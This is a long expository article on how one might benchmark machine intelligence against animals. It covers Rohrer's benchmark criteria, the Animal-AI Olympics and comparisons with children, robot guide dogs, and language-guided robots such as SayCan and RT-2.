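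AGI researchers had not agreed on their goals, so Rohrer could not say exactly what a suitable benchmark would measure. That problem remains. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that some people define AGI by test scores and others by its internal workings, its economic impact or "vibes".

Breadth means that success requires solving many kinds of problem, preferably without built-in knowledge of each one. Chess fails this criterion because a program can play at human level and be no use for anything else. Rohrer understood that researchers kept narrowing their tasks because narrow tasks produce more impressive results and please funders. He preferred to keep the tasks broad, as he did with BECCA, and thought that raising the standard gradually was closer to how animal intelligence evolved.

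Rohrer's third criterion, specificity, requires a benchmark to give a number. The name is confusing because the criterion has nothing to do with narrow tasks. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, doesn't meet it because the only results are pass and fail. The test can't distinguish between two machines that both fail, even if one is much better.

Low cost covers time, money, power and anything else in short supply. A test that measured a machine in every possible environment would be as broad as possible, but nobody could finish it. Rohrer considered simplicity desirable but not essential. A benchmark is simple if someone with only a high-school education could understand it from a short description. A weighted average of 300 scores, with weights from a formula that only specialists can read, would not be simple. Rohrer hoped that a good tagline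 would keep press coverage accurate, but the COSPAL story suggests that a tagline also needs to be backed by a test.

A benchmark has range if it gives meaningful results for both crude and advanced machines. BECCA's nine-position task lacks range because a far better program could score no higher than BECCA did. Cooking dinner in a stranger's kitchen would also have lacked range in 2010, because nearly every robot would have scored zero.

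The last criterion, task focus, means scoring what a machine does regardless of how it works. A benchmark that gave marks for resembling a brain would fail this criterion. Although Rohrer's own program had "brain-emulating" in its name, he thought arguments about biological plausibility mostly revealed the technical biases of the people making them. Artificial neural networks imitate some circuits in the brain, yet researchers dispute whether they work in a biologically plausible way. The route-finding method A* has no obvious counterpart in the brain but can mimic some human behaviour.

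Rohrer also argued that a benchmark should not neglect perception and physical action, because the abilities all mammals use to find food and avoid threats came before advanced reasoning. He was responding to the view that a benchmark should consist only of analytical problems because advanced reasoning sets people apart.

### Which animal does a machine match?

Rohrer suggested getting a finer result from something like the Turing test by comparing machines with people of different ages, instead of setting one threshold at a typical adult. Other researchers had already proposed such a "cognitive age". Rohrer extended it to other species, so that a machine's score would correspond to a "cognitive equivalent organism". A robot might start at the level of an insect and progress to the level of a dog.

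This would give "dog-level" a definite meaning if dogs had taken the test. They can't take a Turing test, so the tasks would have to be physical ones that both a dog and a robot can attempt. The organisms would also have to be ranked in a single order, which is hard to defend given the evidence on dogs, chimpanzees and pigeons.

Rohrer allowed for a benchmark with several scores per machine, and suggested measuring the gap between two machines with a standard formula for distance:

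distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

where a₁ and b₁ are the two machines' scores on the first task, and so on. The same formula could compare a machine with an animal, but the answer needs care. Suppose a dog scores 8 out of 10 for following a pointing finger and 2 for pulling the right string. One robot scores 8 and 8, and another scores 2 and 2. Both are at a distance of 6 from the dog, although the first equals or beats it at everything and the second can't follow a point. A single distance can mislead just as an average can.

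### The direction task, the battery and the errand

Rohrer (2011), in *Accelerating progress in Artificial General Intelligence*, outlined two benchmarks for natural world interaction, his term for pursuing arbitrary goals in physical settings not known in advance. In the first, the direction task, a human coach directs a machine to perform a new task in an unfamiliar environment, such as stacking the chairs in a school hall it has never entered. Sandia wanted something close to this for soldiers. Rohrer called the task extremely broad but conceded that it "may be idealistic".

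He also said that it would need further definition, and one thing to define is how much help the coach can give. A coach who says "stack the chairs" leaves nearly everything to the robot, but if the coach dictates each movement of the gripper, most of the credit for the stacked chairs should go to the coach.

The second benchmark, the AGI battery, consists of more specific tasks suited to the systems that existed at the time. It is somewhat less broad than the first, but researchers could use its results right away, though it too needed further definition. Rohrer gave search and retrieve as an example of a task it might include.

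In the search and retrieve task from Rohrer's 2012 account of BECCA, a robot receives an instruction to enter an environment and fetch an object, and it earns a reward when it returns with the right one. The instruction can be spoken, written, pictorial or a gesture, and Rohrer set no limits on the environment, the object or the robot's body. Owners of gifted word learner dogs run a small version of this test when they ask for a named toy from the next room. The task also covers sending a drone to fetch a rucksack from a mountainside, or a robot to fetch a frightened cat from a house full of smoke.

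The reward rule is clear but leaves a lot out. A robot would earn the same reward even if it broke down two doors on its way to the cup or took all day. Rohrer's imaginary company made a similar mistake by counting only injuries. A usable version of the rule would need a time limit and penalties for damage.

### What 12 out of 20 means

Nobody could test a robot on every task in the physical world, so Rohrer's solution was to draw tasks at random and treat the result as an estimate of its overall performance. A mediocre all-rounder would also tend to score higher than a specialist on a random sample, which fits his preference for breadth.

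Suppose a robot attempts 20 randomly drawn tasks and passes 12, which gives it a score of 60%. The usual measure of how far such a score is likely to be from the true one is the standard error:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number attempted. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. The Wilson method, which works better than simpler ones for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. So the robot might fail most of the tasks in the pool, or it might pass more than three-quarters of them.

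A rival that passed 9 of the 20 would score 45%, with an interval of about 26% to 66%, which overlaps heavily with the first robot's. Giving both robots the same tasks, as Rohrer proposed, ensures that neither gets an easier set. But if the better robot passed the same 9 tasks as its rival and 3 more, only those 3 would be evidence that it is better. If the robots were equally good, 3 tasks on which they differed would all favor the same robot a quarter of the time, just as three tosses of a fair coin all come up the same way a quarter of the time.

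### Who fills the pool?

The interval covers only the random error from sampling tasks, but the choice of the pool they are drawn from can change the score just as much. If a robot passes 90% of indoor tasks and 30% of outdoor ones, its true score is 60% on a pool split evenly between the two, 78% if four-fifths of the tasks are indoors, and 42% if four-fifths are outdoors. Drawing more tasks would only make the estimate for the chosen pool more precise.

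Rohrer's definition of natural world interaction doesn't specify the mixture of tasks to test. It covers every task in which someone pursues a goal in a physical environment, including those that involve speech and games, but nobody has a list of these tasks to draw from. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), whose own proposal is restricted to games, acknowledges that a general benchmark with a single score has to give each environment a weight, and that restricting the set of environments introduces a bias.

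Including every environment also causes problems. *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out that most environments don't discriminate between machines, because all the machines score the same or get stuck after a few steps. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes randomly generating worlds that are as different as possible, with nothing in common except that each has some regularities. That would keep researchers from picking their favourite tasks, but somebody would still have to write the generator, and the proposal leaves many details unspecified. A robot's score in such worlds might also be a poor predictor of how it would perform in a barn.

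The pool of tasks should therefore depend on the claim. For Rohrer's military robots, soldiers could have listed the jobs they wanted done. For a dog-level robot, the pool should contain things that dogs do, since a dog would fail many of the tasks in a pool meant to cover all human activity. In either case, the robots' builders should not choose the tasks, and they should not see which ones are drawn until their robots are finished. Current results also depend on the tasks tested. Brown University's *What can dogs tell us about how robots can locate objects?* (2026) reports an 89% success rate for finding objects from words and gestures, but that figure applies only to the searches in the study.

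### Scoring the tests themselves

Rohrer criticised the Turing test for giving only a pass or a fail. The other verdicts below come from applying his definitions to the two tests, assuming the goal is a machine that acts in the physical world.

| Criterion | Search and retrieve | Turing test |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Fair: rewards useful physical work, but ignores damage and delay | Poor: requires no physical action |
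| Breadth | Good if places and objects vary, though every task is an errand | Good for conversation, absent for movement |
| Specificity | Poor for one errand, better for a fixed set | Poor: pass or fail |
| Low cost | Good for one errand, poor for a fair sample | Good: needs only judges and conversations |
| Simplicity | Good | Good |
| Range | Good: errands can be very easy or very hard | Poor: uninformative far from the threshold |
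| Task focus | Good | Good |

Search and retrieve does better overall, but how it rates on specificity and cost depends on how many tasks the robot performs. A single task is cheap but gives only a pass or a fail, like the Turing test. Measuring a percentage precisely requires a large sample of tasks. If the robot passed 60% of its tasks, 80 tasks would narrow the interval to about 49% to 70%, and 500 would narrow it to about 56% to 64%. As a rule, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many tasks.

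Testing a wide range of errands adds to the work. With ten places, ten objects and Rohrer's four kinds of instruction, there are 400 different errands. If each takes an hour, including the time to put everything back, one full run takes ten 40-hour weeks for one robot. A sample of 20 is practical but would include only about five errands with each kind of instruction, too few to show whether the robot understands gestures. The total also doesn't show which errands a robot can do, since two robots could each pass 12 of the 20 and have only four successes in common.

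The freedom to use any place, object or body makes comparison harder still. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of software agents, treats a puzzle with a changed description or no images as a different test, even if the underlying puzzle is the same, and compares agents only on identical versions. By that standard, two laboratories are running different tests if one sends a wheeled robot for a cup and the other sends a drone for a set of keys. If both report 60%, they learn little about which robot is better.

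Rohrer suggested that competitions could reduce the cost, since the teams would share the expense of building the course and judging the results. Every robot would also face the same errands. But the organisers still have to build each place and supply each object, so they will be tempted to reuse a few of them, and the teams will learn what to expect. One remedy is to change the rooms and objects each year while keeping the rules and scoring fixed, although the scores from a hard year would then look worse than those from an easy one. Running a few dogs through the course each year would help show how hard it was.

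## Tests borrowed from animal psychology

A competition of roughly this kind, the Animal-AI Olympics, took place in 2019, though in a simulation and without any dogs. The organisers rebuilt experiments from animal psychology inside a computer game and invited programmers to submit agents, which are programs that observe the game's world and act in it. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes building agents with the nonverbal common sense of many animals as an open challenge.

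### The arena and its rules

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple game played in a fenced square arena 40 units wide. The agent is a ball one unit across. It can roll forwards or backwards and turn six degrees at a time, but it can't jump or pick anything up. It sees through a single camera and senses its own speed. Experimenters add ramps, tunnels, pushable boxes, and opaque and transparent walls.

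Food takes the form of coloured spheres. Touching a green one earns points and ends the attempt, while touching a yellow one earns points and usually lets the agent carry on. If the agent touches a red sphere or a red patch of floor, it loses points and the attempt ends. It also loses a little at every step, for a total of one point over the whole time limit. This puts it under pressure to hurry, like a hungry laboratory animal.

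*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an updated version of the arena, gives an example of a hidden-food task. The agent is held still, facing a blue wall, while a green sphere that serves as food drops behind the wall. The agent can then move, but it can no longer see the sphere and has to go round the wall to reach it.

Suppose the food sphere is worth 1 point, the time limit is 500 steps and the pass mark is 0.5. An agent turns 30 degrees (5 steps), rolls past the end of the wall (60 steps), turns 90 degrees (15 steps) and rolls to the food (40 steps). This takes 120 steps, so the agent scores 1 − 120/500 = 0.76 and passes. A second agent explores the far corner first and reaches the food after 300 steps, so it scores 0.4 and fails. An agent that never finds the food scores −1.

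Each of the 300 tests in the Animal-AI competition came in three slightly different variations, and an agent had to pass all three to pass the test, according to the instructions to entrants. If its successes were independent, an agent with an 80% chance of passing each variation would pass the test only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

### Why the organisers kept the tests secret

Programmers received the arena and all its objects and could train their agents however they liked, but they didn't know what the tests would be. According to GoodAI's *Animal AI Olympics results*, they also had the names and short descriptions of the ten categories, and could see their agents' scores for each category during the competition. *Challenge Accepted* (2019) explains that the tests were kept secret because an animal in an experiment doesn't know the exact task in advance either.

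Beyret's group trained an agent on mazes of two by two cells, and it solved 99% of new mazes of that type. It solved 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of scrambled ones and 41% of circular ones. A second agent, trained only among randomly placed walls, solved just 64% of the two-by-two mazes but nearly matched the first on circular ones, at 39%. Testing only on two-by-two mazes would have greatly overstated the first agent's ability to navigate.

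### Agents against children

Halfway through the competition, the best entries were scoring around 40%. An agent called Trrrrr eventually won, and one called ironbar came second. On delayed gratification, where the agent has to pass up a small reward for a larger one later, Trrrrr scored highest with 16 out of 30, and the ten best teams averaged 34%, according to the competition's site, Animal-AI Olympics.

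Beyret's group had said that people score close to 100% on these tests. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, checked this by giving 40 of the tasks to children aged 6 to 10, who played at home on a keyboard. The children had twice as long for each task, to make up for their slower reactions. After excluding children and agents that did badly on the simplest tasks, the researchers compared 52 children with 30 of the agents. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%.

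The table's last column gives the chance that a randomly picked agent did better than a randomly picked child, counting ties as half. If the two groups did equally well, that chance would be 50%.

| Category | What the player has to do | Agent beats child |
|---|---|---|
| Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | 35% |
| Preferences | Choose the better reward | 43% |
| Obstacles | Get round or over things in the way | 3% |
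| Avoidance | Keep off harmful areas | 17% |
| Spatial reasoning | Work out where food must be | 13% |
| Generalisation | Cope with new colours and shapes | 10% |
| Internal modelling | Keep going when the lights go out | 19% |
| Object permanence | Find food that has gone out of sight | 5% |
| Numerosity | Choose between larger numbers of rewards | 14% |
| Causal reasoning | Push objects to get at food | 25% |

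The agents did about as well as the children only in the first two categories. The children also did badly at causal reasoning, so the agents' 25% there doesn't mean they were good at it. Overall, Trrrrr and ironbar each scored at about the 22nd percentile of the children, so roughly four in five children beat them.

However, people scored far below 100%. The average child fell short of the average pass mark, although at least six children solved each task. Age made little difference, but children who often played joystick games tended to do better, so the tests partly measured skill at computer games. Nobody supervised the children, so parents may have helped.

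Later agents have not done better than the winners of 2019. In a study of the updated arena, published in a journal in February 2025, Voudouris and colleagues trained Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement learning program that had done very well in Minecraft. Its 25 million training steps included one variation of every test, a third of the exam. It would still have come only 25th out of 64, two places ahead of a program that followed a few hand-written rules. PPO, the standard learning method that both winning teams had adapted, did worst. With the same training as Dreamer-v3, it would have come 61st, one place behind a program that moved at random. Trrrrr's makers had trained their version of PPO for 70 million steps on lessons they designed themselves, so the choice of training seems to matter a great deal.

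### Language models in the arena

Language models start with a lot of knowledge about walls and balls, at least in words. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could use it. Each model had three attempts at each of the 40 tasks that the children had played. The models received a picture of the arena and replied with short commands, such as to turn 90 degrees or go forward ten units. They could also write out their reasoning before moving.

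The models completed some tasks in the first two categories and had occasional successes in a few others, but scored close to zero on most of the rest. The children did clearly better overall, and the models never beat the ten best agents of 2019. Mecattaf's group then showed the models a worked example with pictures, much as the children had watched a two-minute video. This made no notable difference overall, though GPT-4o improved on two of the three categories the group retested.

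These scores may understate what the models understood. A child could react to every movement on the screen, but a model saw only one picture after each batch of commands, so if it turned right round, it never saw food to its side. Models often nearly lined up with the food, rolled just past it and had to start again, and they could send at most 30 batches per attempt. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been harder than the reasoning they wanted to test. The models also date from 2024 and are well behind today's, so their results are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

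### How a pass can mislead

An agent can find hidden food without keeping track of where it went. If the arena contains only one wall, an agent that always looks behind walls will pass the hidden-food task. So will an agent that has learned to head for blue things, if the wall is blue. Dogs that pass invisible displacement tests may also be following a simple rule rather than keeping track of the hidden object.

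Experimenters deal with this by adding control conditions, which change something that shouldn't matter or remove a cue they suspect the agent is using. With two walls, they can vary which one hides the food. They can repaint the walls to see whether the agent relies on the colour blue. They can put the food behind a transparent wall to see whether an agent that fails when the food is hidden can get round a wall at all.

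The comparison with children included several changes of this kind. Agents did much worse on a simple food-fetching task when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours. Trrrrr passed a task where the food was inside a Y-shaped fence, but failed a similar one where Trrrrr itself started inside the fence. Most children coped with such changes. In the delayed gratification tests, ironbar passed a task with the lights on and Trrrrr passed one with the lights going out, but each failed the task that the other passed. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that neither agent could delay gratification in general, and that something about each task happened to suit one of them.

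A category's name is therefore a poor guide to how an agent passed it. "Internal modelling" is supposed to require the player to remember a layout in the dark, but the program with hand-written rules was competitive there. The two best agents also outscored the average child on some of the tasks in the dark, but they received their speed directly as numbers, while children had to read it off a display as they played.

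Failures can also be informative. Trrrrr's makers had rewarded it during training for moving upwards, so that it would look for ramps. In one test, food dropped into a hole, and Trrrrr kept circling on a large ramp instead of searching for it. In another, food lay behind a transparent barrier, and both top agents drove into the barrier and kept pushing. Dogs make a similar mistake at fences, though they can learn the way round by watching a person.

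### Working back from scores to abilities

Control tasks produce a pattern of passes and failures, and someone has to interpret it. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, do this with a measurement layout, a statistical model of how the demands of each task draw on a player's abilities. A very simple layout for hidden food might be:

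chance of passing = chance of managing the route × chance of keeping track of the food

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks with hidden food and 100 with the same routes but visible food. The tasks with visible food require only the first ability, so each agent's results on them give an estimate of that ability.

| | Food in view | Food hidden | Estimated chance of keeping track |
|---|---|---|---|
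| Agent A | 90 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 18/90 = 20% |
| Agent B | 25 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20/25 = 80% |

Agents A and B score almost the same on hidden food because A gets around well but forgets the food, while B usually remembers where the food is but is bad at getting there. Counting only the hidden tasks, or adding up all 200 results, would not reveal B's better memory.

A full measurement layout includes more abilities and lets tasks vary in how much of each they require, for instance by placing the food farther away. The calculation then estimates the abilities from the results. It starts with a wide range of possible levels for each ability and gives more weight to those that would make the observed passes and failures likely. This produces a range for each ability, which stays wide if there are few results.

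Burden and colleagues applied the method to a set of object-permanence tests with basic control tasks mixed in. They also built 30 artificial agents with known abilities so they could check the method's results. Some, called Achilles Heel agents, had object permanence but, like Agent B, were weak in some other respect. Others, called Fraudsters, lacked object permanence but behaved in sophisticated ways that looked like it.

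Systems that pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure are harder to detect. A test can only distinguish between explanations that its designers have thought of and included tasks for. If the food always ends up behind the wall nearest to where it vanished, a system that simply goes to that wall will get the same results as one that remembers the food, and statistical analysis can't tell them apart. The designers would have to add a task in which the two strategies lead to different places.

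### What the simulation leaves out

An obvious objection to all these tests is that they leave out smell and limit touch to a change in speed. The arena floor is flat apart from the ramps, and the agent has no legs. A high score doesn't show that an agent could cross rough ground, which is also true of most laboratory tests of dogs.

Beyret's group deliberately left out a complicated body because it would add other reasons for failure. If a four-legged robot doesn't reach the hidden food, it may have forgotten the food or fallen over. The group planned to add liquids, ropes and soft objects in later versions. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) instead gives the agent limbs. The simulated arena still has gravity, friction and collisions, and an experimenter can run the same task thousands of times without anything breaking.

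This is a good defence of using the arena to study memory and reasoning about objects, but a weaker one of using it to test whether a machine matches a dog. Psychologists remove odours from a maze because a rat could use them to find food without remembering where it was. But a search dog's job is to use odours, so a test that excludes them measures spatial memory better and a dog's overall ability less well.

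A second objection is that a task can change meaning when it moves from an animal to a machine, or even from a table to a screen. Human infants can pull a string to bring an object closer at about 42 weeks. In the arena, children aged 6 to 10 mostly failed the equivalent task, which required using a large hook to drag food off a red patch. They surely still had the ability they'd had as babies, but the game had no "pull" action, so they had to back into the hook or turn away from the food and push. The hook was also too big to see all at once.

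Voudouris and colleagues answer that this is why people should take the tests too. Otherwise, researchers might have treated a failure as a flaw in the machines when children also find the task difficult. Voudouris's group hopes to let animals play as well, with a joystick or touchscreen, or in a physical copy of the arena. Other researchers have already collected data from primates in a virtual world. But the comparisons so far are with children, so no score in the arena can be called dog-level until some dogs have taken the tests. Beyret's remark that animals can solve most of the tests is based on the original experiments.

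### The guide dog's exam

People who train dogs for a job have to test whether the dogs can do it, and they care much less about how the dogs do it. Working-dog standards are therefore a natural test of the second meaning of dog-level, usefulness in a dog's job. Each job needs its own test. *Assistance dogs*, a draft European training standard, deals separately with guide dogs, hearing dogs, medical alert dogs and several other kinds.

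Guide dogs are a demanding example. The International Guide Dog Federation sets standards for its member organisations and reassesses them every five years, according to its *IGDF Standards Overview*. The current edition took effect on 1 January 2026, according to its *Summary of Standards 2026* (2026). Formal training takes several months, and most puppies bred by guide-dog schools don't become guide dogs, as Faunalytics' *Let Me Lead* notes. A robot could therefore fail as a guide dog and still be as useful as many dogs.

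A guide dog learns to set off and change direction on command, lead its handler around obstacles, and stop at kerbs and for oncoming vehicles. It can also learn the way to particular places, but it doesn't normally decide where to go. According to AKC's *7 things you probably didn't know about guide dogs*, the handler gives directions and the dog helps to carry them out safely.

The dog must also know when not to obey. If the handler says "forward" and a car is coming, the dog should stay where it is, which trainers call intelligent disobedience. This ability is easy to test badly. Suppose a robot receives 100 commands, ten of them dangerous. A robot that always obeys will be right 90% of the time but will lead its handler into danger ten times, while one that never moves will refuse all ten dangerous commands but be useless. A fair test has to report both the share of safe commands that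 the robot obeys and the share of dangerous ones that it refuses. The safe commands serve the same purpose as the visible food in the arena.

### Robots on the harness

Many studies of robot guide dogs have not tested whether the robot can do the job by itself. In *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025), 18 visually impaired people aged 34 to 77 held a harness handle and walked with a four-legged robot. Fifteen normally used a white cane and three a guide dog. The researchers used the "wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly controls some or all of what the machine does. This is a sensible way to learn what people want from a robot before anyone has built it, but it doesn't test whether the robot could guide them across a road by itself.

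Such studies have turned up requirements that an engineer might miss. For *Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots* (2025), researchers interviewed four handlers and two trainers, watched the handlers and their dogs on familiar routes, and then walked blindfolded with guide dogs themselves. They concentrated on making the robot walk quietly and steadily. Blind people listen to their surroundings to know where they are, and Doore and colleagues found that a robot's footsteps interfere with this, according to the literature review in *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026). The same review describes other researchers' robots that stay steadier when the handler tugs at them.

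The test closest to a real dog's exam comes from *GuideNav* (2025). Three experienced guide-dog handlers, two of them totally blind or able to perceive only light, tried the robot in a field study. *GuideNav* also copied an official guide-dog evaluation. A blindfolded professional trainer walked a standard course with the robot while a second trainer assessed it by the criteria used for dogs. This comes close to what Rohrer wanted from a benchmark, since a dog and a machine can attempt the same task. But a trial with one trainer on one course can expose a robot's faults without giving a reliable success rate, and a professional trainer may find the robot easier to follow than a new user would.

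*Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* adds that a robot doing a guide dog's job must avoid obstacles that endanger only its handler. A knee-high robot, for example, can walk under a low branch that will hit the handler in the face. Research on robot guides has concentrated on whether the robot itself can get through and has paid little attention to whether the person can follow.

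## Giving robots orders in plain language

A guide dog follows a limited set of taught commands. Rohrer wanted a robot that would follow general commands in plain English, including ones it had never heard before. Suppose someone says, "Bring me something to wipe up this spill." The robot has to find the spill to know what "this" refers to. Because the command doesn't name an object to bring, the robot also has to work out that a sponge or a towel would do, and then look for one.

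Dogs don't understand orders like this, not even the few that learn the names of objects. An owner could teach a dog to fetch a cloth on hearing "spill", but the word would only be a cue for a trick, and the dog would presumably bring the same cloth for a spilled box of nails. There are too many possible orders to teach each one this way. Ten verbs, fifty objects and twenty places make 10,000 orders of the form "put the cup on the shelf", and a person who knows those eighty words can follow nearly all of them the first time.

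So Rohrer's plain-English condition goes beyond what a dog can do. A robot that couldn't follow the spill order might still match a dog's other abilities, and if it could follow twenty fixed commands, it could do many of a working dog's jobs.

### From the words to the sponge

The robot first has to convert the spoken order into a form a program can use, usually text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the official description of a model small enough to run on the robot itself, lists text and images among the inputs. Speech recognition can supply the text, but a transcript leaves out information, such as the look or gesture toward the puddle that probably accompanied the word "this".

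The next step is grounding, which means linking words to the objects, places and actions they refer to. In one example from Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence*, the user asks the model to find a spill in a photograph, and the model returns the corners of a box around it. The model can also return a single point as two numbers between 0 and 1,000, the first measured down the image and the second across, so (500, 250) is halfway down and a quarter of the way across. To reach for an object at that point, the robot also needs to know how far away it is. The sponge may be harder to ground than the spill, because it could be in another room.

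The robot then has to choose its steps, such as finding a sponge, picking it up, carrying it to the speaker and handing it over. It also has to turn each step into movement, which can be most of the work even when the plan describes the step in a few words. To pick up the sponge, the robot must adjust every joint in its arm many times a second and close its fingers at the right moment, or it will push the sponge off the counter.

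Finally, the robot has to check the result. If it misses the object and doesn't notice, it will return to the speaker empty-handed. If an errand has five steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole errand will work only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the robot notices every failure and can retry each step once with the same odds, it will succeed about 99% of the time.

### Hand-written rules and learned grounding

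Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which he wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, took typed English orders and moved blocks and pyramids with a simulated arm. Winograd wrote its grammar and planning rules by hand. SHRDLU found "the red block on the table" by turning the phrase into a small search over a list of everything in its world. When a user told it to grasp the pyramid and there were several, it replied that it didn't understand which one the user meant.

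SHRDLU's conversations still look impressive, but it worked from a list of objects that was always complete and correct, while a real robot has only what its sensors pick up. Winograd also had to supply the meaning of every word, so nobody could ask SHRDLU for something to wipe up a spill without first writing rules for spills, wiping and sponges.

Tellex, Kollar and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, trained a program on examples to link words to things. They showed people videos of a simulated forklift and asked them to write commands for what it did. From these commands, with the phrases matched to objects, places and movements, the program learned to estimate how well a phrase fits a possible meaning. Given a new command, the program used its grammar to split it into phrases, then searched for the set of meanings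 that fitted best overall.

Suppose a room contains two sponges and the order mentions "the sponge on the counter". With made-up scores, the program might give both objects 0.9 for "sponge", but for "on the counter" give the first 0.8 and the second 0.1. Multiplying the scores gives 0.72 for the first sponge and 0.09 for the second, so the robot selects the first. The method can handle wording that no programmer foresaw, but the forklift still relied on a map of labelled objects, and commands about pallets and trucks contain no information about what sponges are for.

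### SayCan: what is useful and what is possible

Large language models pick up that kind of knowledge because people have written a great deal about cleaning up spills. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected a language model to a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. In one of their examples, someone has spilled a drink. A language model on its own may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot can't use it.

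Their system, SayCan, restricts the language model to a list of skills that the robot has learned, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". It gives every skill a score:

score = chance that the skill is a useful next step × chance that the robot can do it now

The first number comes from the language model. SayCan gives it the order and the beginning of a numbered plan, then calculates how probable each skill's description is as the next line. The second number comes from reinforcement learning. During training, a skill earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected reward in a given situation equals its chance of success.

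Here is how the calculation might go when no sponge is in view. The numbers are made up.

| Possible step | Useful next? | Possible now? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Go to the counter | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The language model gives picking up the sponge a higher score, but the robot goes to the counter. SayCan then adds that step to the plan and recalculates all the scores. If the sponge is now in front of the camera, picking it up might score 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, easily the highest. The process repeats until the most probable next line is "done". The website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a similar real case, in which the language model gave picking up the sponge a higher score, but the second number changed the choice to "find a sponge".

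Ahn's group tested SayCan on 101 orders involving 15 objects and five places. Three people judged each attempt, and two of them had to agree that it had succeeded. In a mock kitchen where the robot had trained, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of the orders and the robot carried out 74%. In the real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The results in the real kitchen varied a good deal with the kind of order:

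| Kind of order | Example | Correct plan | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | "Let go of the coke can" | 93% | 87% |
| Abstract noun | "Bring me a fruit" | 60% | 40% |
| Abstract verb | "Restock the rice chips on the far counter" | 93% | 73% |
| Exact wording | "Move the rice chips to the far counter" | 93% | 47% |
| Dependent on the current situation | Put the coke on the counter, when the robot may already be holding it | 64% | 55% |
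| Members of the public's own words | "My favorite drink is redbull, bring one" | 73% | 60% |
| Many steps | Throw away a spilled coke and bring something to clean with | 73% | 47% |

Most rows contain only 15 orders, so a single order changes the result by about seven percentage points. The rows for abstract verbs and exact wording contain the same requests in different words, and SayCan planned both sets equally well. But the robot carried out 11 orders from one set and only 7 from the other. The difference came from its movements, which shows how much luck in moving the arm can affect the results of what looks like a language test.

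The second number clearly helps. Without it, correct planning in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%, and for orders that depended on the current situation it fell from 64% to 18%. Overall, this grounding roughly halved planning errors, a more modest gain than the near doubling of performance claimed in the paper's introduction. The language model was also necessary. When Ahn's group passed the 101 orders straight to the network that controlled the robot's movements, the robot carried out none of them.

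About two-thirds of SayCan's errors came from the language model, which often ended long jobs too early, for example after bringing one object out of two. SayCan also had trouble with negation. A request for a snack that isn't an apple contains the word "apple", which makes the model more likely to suggest one. Having the model write a short explanation before choosing helped, though the paper gives only a few successful examples, not a success rate. Using a stronger language model, without improving the arm, raised correct planning from 70% to 84% and successful execution from 61% to 74%.

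SayCan's list of skills limited what it could do. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test orders correctly, but the robot carried out only a third of them. SayCan also had no proper way to check whether a step had worked, so a failure affected its plan only if the next set of scores happened to reflect it. A follow-up called Inner Monologue gave the language model written reports of what had happened, including whether the last step had succeeded.

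### Programs that write programs

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a language model write a short computer program for each order instead of choosing from a list. The robot's engineers supply functions for finding and moving things, and the model combines them. For the spill, it might write something like this:

```
for name in ["sponge", "towel", "paper towel"]:
    item = find(name)
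    if item:
        pick_up(item)
        bring_to(speaker)
        break
```

The program tries the sponge first, takes the towel if there is no sponge, and stops once it has delivered something. Code can also express instructions that are hard to give as a list of skills, such as repeating a step for every cup on the table or moving an object ten centimetres to the left. But the program relies on the functions it calls. If `pick_up` drops the sponge, this program will deliver nothing and finish without an error, because it doesn't check the result.

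### One network from picture to movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. In 2023, Zitkovich, Yu and colleagues introduced the name and an influential early example in *RT-2*. They started with a model that had learned from pictures and text on the web, then trained it further on recordings of robots doing tasks.

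RT-2 represents movements as text and produces them the way a language model produces words. Each command to the arm consists of eight numbers: one for whether the job is finished, three for how far to move the hand, three for how far to turn it, and one for the gripper. RT-2 divides the range of each movement into 256 steps, so if the hand can move 10 centimetres at a time, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. After the robot moves, the camera takes a new picture and the network produces eight more numbers.

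Because RT-2 had learned from both the web and robot recordings, it could connect a robot's movements with things that appeared in none of the recordings. When asked for an improvised hammer, it chose a rock. It succeeded about 62% of the time with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. It could apply a familiar grasp to a new object, but it couldn't learn a new physical skill, such as wringing out a sponge, from the web.

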